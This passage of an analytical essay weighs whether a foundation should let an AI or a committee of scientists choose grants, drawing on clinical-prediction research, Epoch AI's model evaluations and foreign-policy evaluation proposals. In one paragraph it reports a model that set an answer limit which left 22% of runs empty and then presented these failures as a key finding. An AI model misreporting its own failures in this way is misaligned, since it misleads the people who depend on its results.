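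Dawes, Faust and Meehl accepted that people sometimes know something a formula leaves out. Meehl's example was a formula that predicts someone will make their weekly trip to the cinema when they have just broken a leg. But when clinicians were free to overrule a formula, they found exceptions too often, and more of their corrections were wrong than right. People may make the same mistake in open-ended work, because almost every strategic decision looks like a special case to those making it.

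Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) brought the argument much closer to strategy and policy. Over about two decades, 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living made more than 80,000 forecasts. Most questions had three possible answers, such as rise, fall or stay the same. The experts did little better in their own specialisms than outside them, and crude rules, such as assuming that a recent trend would continue, matched or beat them. When the experts were wrong, many said that they had almost been right or had only got the timing wrong.

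### When experience teaches

Critics of the inference reply that choosing a strategy is a different kind of task from predicting grades, and that skill at one may not carry over to the other. To assess this, it helps to know when people acquire skill from experience. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to settle that question in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They expected to disagree, because Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuition fails and Klein had spent his studying experts whose intuition works, but they mostly agreed.

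The fire commanders Klein studied usually thought of a single plan, imagined how it would go and changed it if they saw a problem. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could spot babies with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Kahneman, on the other hand, had once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell how each would do, and remained sure after the training school's results showed that the assessments were almost worthless.

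Kahneman and Klein concluded that two conditions separate these cases. The situation must contain regularities to learn, and the person must have had long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. The person's confidence is a poor guide. Uncertainty alone doesn't rule out skill, since a good poker player loses many hands but still makes moves that reliably improve the odds. Larrick and Feiler's handbook chapter, *Expertise in Decision Making*, sets nearly the same conditions.

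The foundation's committee does not meet the feedback condition. A member who serves for five years votes on 1,000 applications and leaves before any ten-year results arrive. So the critics' point does not help the committee much. If skill needs feedback, its members have had little chance to become skilled at choosing projects for their long-term impact, even if they are good at spotting flawed experiments.

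The measured tasks may also resemble the unmeasured ones more than the critics think. *Expertise*, a text on corporate decisions, notes that most fields in which simple algorithms beat experts lacked one of the conditions for learning. Recruiters, for example, seldom see how their choices turn out. The researchers in those studies had recorded outcomes, but the experts, like the committee, had often learned little from them.

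The evidence in favor of formulas carries over much less well. Sarbin's clerk had an equation based on earlier students' grades, but nobody can fit an equation to ten-year impact without a record of it. A language model has had extensive feedback on mathematics and code, but hardly any on which research strategies paid off. Meehl's tradition therefore gives the foundation a good reason to doubt its committee but a much weaker reason to trust an AI.

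One result from that tradition could apply here because it doesn't depend on outcome data. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg, in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted an equation that predicted the clinician's own judgments from 11 test scores. On new cases, the equations were almost always more accurate than the clinicians whose judgments they were fitted to. Goldberg didn't use the correct diagnoses to fit the equations, so their advantage could only have come from consistency. The foundation could build such a model from its committee's old scores. The model would probably remove some noise but keep the committee's biases.

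It's also possible that nobody can do this work well. Kahneman and Klein regarded long-term political events as effectively unpredictable. If ten-year impact is too, the foundation could save money by drawing lots instead. Tetlock's results suggest that some outcomes are predictable, at least over a few years, because statistical models clearly beat the experts.

### A tie on the index

Researchers can test this inference for AI systems by checking whether scores on standard benchmarks predict performance on messier work. Epoch AI did this with its own staff's jobs. In the October round, it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Each model got roughly the background a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google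 account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

The score is the share of rubric items the work met, and 100% would mean Epoch AI could safely automate the task. The table compares the two leading model families' scores with their results on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The index score for Fable 5.2 comes from a November issue of *The Epoch Brief* by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026).

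| Round | Model | Epoch Capabilities Index | Score on Epoch AI's own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | 65% |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 65% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 82% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | About the same | 65% |

In October, Astra scored slightly higher on the index, but the work scores were level. When Hong tested the newer models in November, the index scores were level and the work scores differed. The two rounds may not be strictly comparable, but neither suggests that the foundation can use the index to choose between two strong models.

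Two models with the same index score can still differ substantially in the quality of their real work. Suppose index scores and quality have a correlation of 0.8 across models, which would be high. Among models with the same score, the spread in quality would still be √(1 − 0.8²) = 60% of the spread across all models. The expected gap between two tied models would therefore be only 40% smaller than between two models picked at random. The index is better for ruling out weak models. In October, models with openly available weights struggled even on the well-defined tasks.

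A single number also hides uneven skills. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that Astra set a record on the mathematics version of the index but trailed Fable 5.1 by three points on the software version. Even tests of professional work can rank models differently. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). GDPx leaves out government because it covers the fields in which its makers expect the best models to matter most.

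The kinds of mistakes the models made are more useful to the foundation than the ranking. Hong and colleagues report that in October the models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than at tasks that required judgment. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot study, GPT-6 Astra set such a tight limit on answer length that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. In November the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had difficulty picking out the main findings, though two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

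Epoch AI's study has only 11 tasks. If the gap between two models has a standard deviation of about 25 points across tasks, the average gap has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so an average gap of 17 points would be only a little more than luck could explain. The tasks come from one research organisation, whose staff have an obvious interest in what counts as good enough. The test also gets harder as models improve. For example, Epoch AI dropped a basic charting task, which it now partly automates, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try.

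Using results like these to compare AI with people also assumes that correlations between measured and unmeasured tasks among people hold for AI systems. An exam can predict people's performance at work because those who pass usually have other abilities that the exam doesn't test, such as noticing when an experiment has broken. An AI can pass without having those abilities, so the correlation may not hold, just as a surrogate index built on the committee's grants may mislead when the AI chooses the grants.

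The foundation could look for a trend in the results instead of averaging them. Suppose it tests scientists and an AI on three tasks that are progressively more like choosing grants. The AI leads by 20 points at analysing data and by 10 at finding flaws in proposals, and the two tie at predicting which three-month pilots will work. The AI's average lead is 10 points, but the trend suggests that it would be behind at predicting ten-year impact. Both the Epoch AI results and the shadow evaluations hint that AI systems get worse as tasks become more open-ended. But neither study measured people on the same tasks, so people may get worse by just as much.

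### Splitting the decision into parts

If whole decisions are too hard to score, an organisation may be able to divide them into smaller tasks that it can score. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, propose this for diplomacy, sanctions and the use of force. They first searched 79,954 papers published from 2018 to April 2026 and found 12 that tested AI on such work. Seven of those used games such as *Diplomacy* and *Civilization*, and only five dealt with real foreign policy, for example by testing whether models escalate crises or take sides in territorial disputes.

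The count may be somewhat low, because Pozniak and Sania searched only titles and abstracts, and governments may run secret tests. They checked a sample of 500 papers that their search terms would have excluded and found no relevant ones. But that result is still statistically consistent with a miss rate of up to 0.6%, or about 470 of the 78,584 papers they didn't examine closely. The real number is probably much smaller, since a paper on diplomacy would normally mention it in the abstract. Even if they missed several dozen papers, the literature would still be tiny for work with such high stakes.

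They divide foreign-policy work into five stages and suggest a task for each:

| Stage | What the AI produces | What testers could check |
|---|---|---|
| Research | A map of the parties, their interests and constraints | Missing parties, sources, how clearly it marks uncertainty |
| Analysis | An assessment of whether a conflict is escalating | Calibration, false alarms, resistance to deception |
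| Strategy | A menu of options | Legality, trade-offs, inclusion of peaceful alternatives |
| Execution | Comments on a draft agreement | Accurate citations, ambiguous clauses, obligations |
| Monitoring | A report on whether the parties comply | Consistency over time, handling of conflicting sources |

Each task would have a written specification of what testers can score directly, what experts must judge and what nobody can settle. An accountable person would take back responsibility at every stage. Pozniak and Sania also want to compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. They haven't tried any of this yet, but a government could use it before a negotiation to learn whether an AI invents sources or misses legal obligations.

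It wouldn't learn whether the AI gives good advice overall, because good parts can add up to a bad decision. Suppose a government must choose what to demand in a negotiation and how long a deadline to set, and that the four combinations are worth:

| | Short deadline | Long deadline |
|---|---|---|
| High demand | 0 | 10 |
| Low demand | 8 | 4 |

One team studies the demand without knowing the deadline. It finds that a high demand is worth 5 on average and a low one 6, so it recommends a low demand. Another team studies the deadline and recommends a long one, which is worth 7 on average, compared with 4 for a short one. Both teams calculated correctly, but a low demand with a long deadline is worth only 4, while a high demand with a long deadline is worth 10.

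An average score over the parts can also hide the one error that matters. A map that includes 19 of the 20 parties to a conflict scores 95%, even if the missing party can veto any agreement. Small errors also accumulate. If each of the five stages has a 90% chance of being sound, independently of the others, all five will be sound only 59% of the time. In Epoch AI's October results, the leading models met about two thirds of the rubric items, yet Hong and colleagues write that human work of that quality would have been rejected or sent back on every task.

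Somebody still has to choose from the menu of options, and that choice is the same open-ended decision. Pozniak and Sania give it to people for accountability. On accuracy alone, it may be better to have people supply observations and a formula combine them. In the 1941 electroshock study, many of the scale's 30 items were psychiatrists' own impressions of the patient, and its author chose the weights by judgment. The scale still beat the psychiatric staff by a wide margin, so the psychiatrists seem to have observed patients well but combined their observations poorly.

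Simple addition worked there, and Grove and Meehl found that it usually does. Excluding one unusually large study, formulas that let factors interact improved on simpler ones by only about two percentage points. But those tasks were mostly predictions about patients, students and offenders, who weren't trying to game the formula. In a negotiation, the value of a deadline depends on the demand, and the other side looks for combinations of terms that harm its opponent.

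The foundation would face a milder version of this problem. It could have the AI check each proposal's budget, statistics and originality, and score every check. The 40 proposals with the best marks might all depend on the same laboratory technique, and would all fail if it did. Checking each proposal separately would not reveal this, and a committee working from the AI's summaries might not notice either.

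### Who decides in the meantime

Nobody can settle whether humans or the AI make better decisions, so much depends on who bears the burden of proof. Those who place it on the AI point out that people's failings are familiar and that institutions have had a long time to adapt to them. A committee member can resign or answer questions in public. An AI may fail in ways that nobody has planned for, and if many organisations use the same model, they will all make the same mistake. Pozniak and Sania raise this worry about ministries and allied governments that share a supplier.

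The opposite view follows from the argument of Dawes, Faust and Meehl. The committee is untested too, so the two methods should be treated as equally good and the cheaper one used. Meehl estimated that deciding about a patient in a case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. For open-ended work, the weak point of this view is that it treats a lack of evidence that the committee is better as evidence that the methods are equal, when either could be much better than the other.

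A third approach sets the burden of proof according to how much harm a mistake would do and how easily the organisation could undo it. Suppose the AI is either better or worse than the committee by 10 units of benefit a year, and the foundation would use it for ten years. If it is better, the foundation gains 100 units. If it is worse, the foundation loses 10 units for each year it takes to find out and switch back. If that takes one year, trying the AI is worthwhile when there is more than a 9% chance that it is better. If it takes all ten years, the chance must be above 50%.

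An organisation can only reverse a mistake that it notices. The director of a grant programme can dismiss the AI at any time, but the foundation may not notice for a decade that using it was a mistake. In foreign policy, mistakes are even harder to find and correct. Pozniak and Sania note that states can't experiment in the middle of a crisis and are reluctant to admit errors afterwards.

The people who make the choice may also weigh the losses differently. Lehner and Yeo argued in 2025 that bad decisions weigh more with those who deploy an AI when others can trace them to it. A director who keeps the committee shares the blame for a failed project with a dozen respected scientists, while one who brought in an AI may have to take it alone. If losses from the AI count double, the required chance rises:

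| | Mistake found after one year | Mistake found after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Losses count once | 9% | 50% |
| Losses from the AI count double | 17% | 67% |

Patients waiting for a treatment have no reason to share the director's weighting, since a wasted grant is just as bad for them whoever chose it. Some extra caution is justified if the AI's errors are likely to be repeated elsewhere or to damage trust in the foundation, but any caution beyond that mainly protects the director.

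In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about a much larger version of this choice. Axios reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity should in many cases hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, while the heads of AI at Meta and OpenAI argued for keeping people in charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that he favoured giving up human control.

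Switching back to human judgment also requires people who are skilled at choosing grants. According to Kahneman and Klein, people need long practice to become skilled, and a committee that only approves an AI's list gets very little. If the foundation wants the option of switching back, it will have to keep paying scientists to read applications and choose some of the grants themselves.
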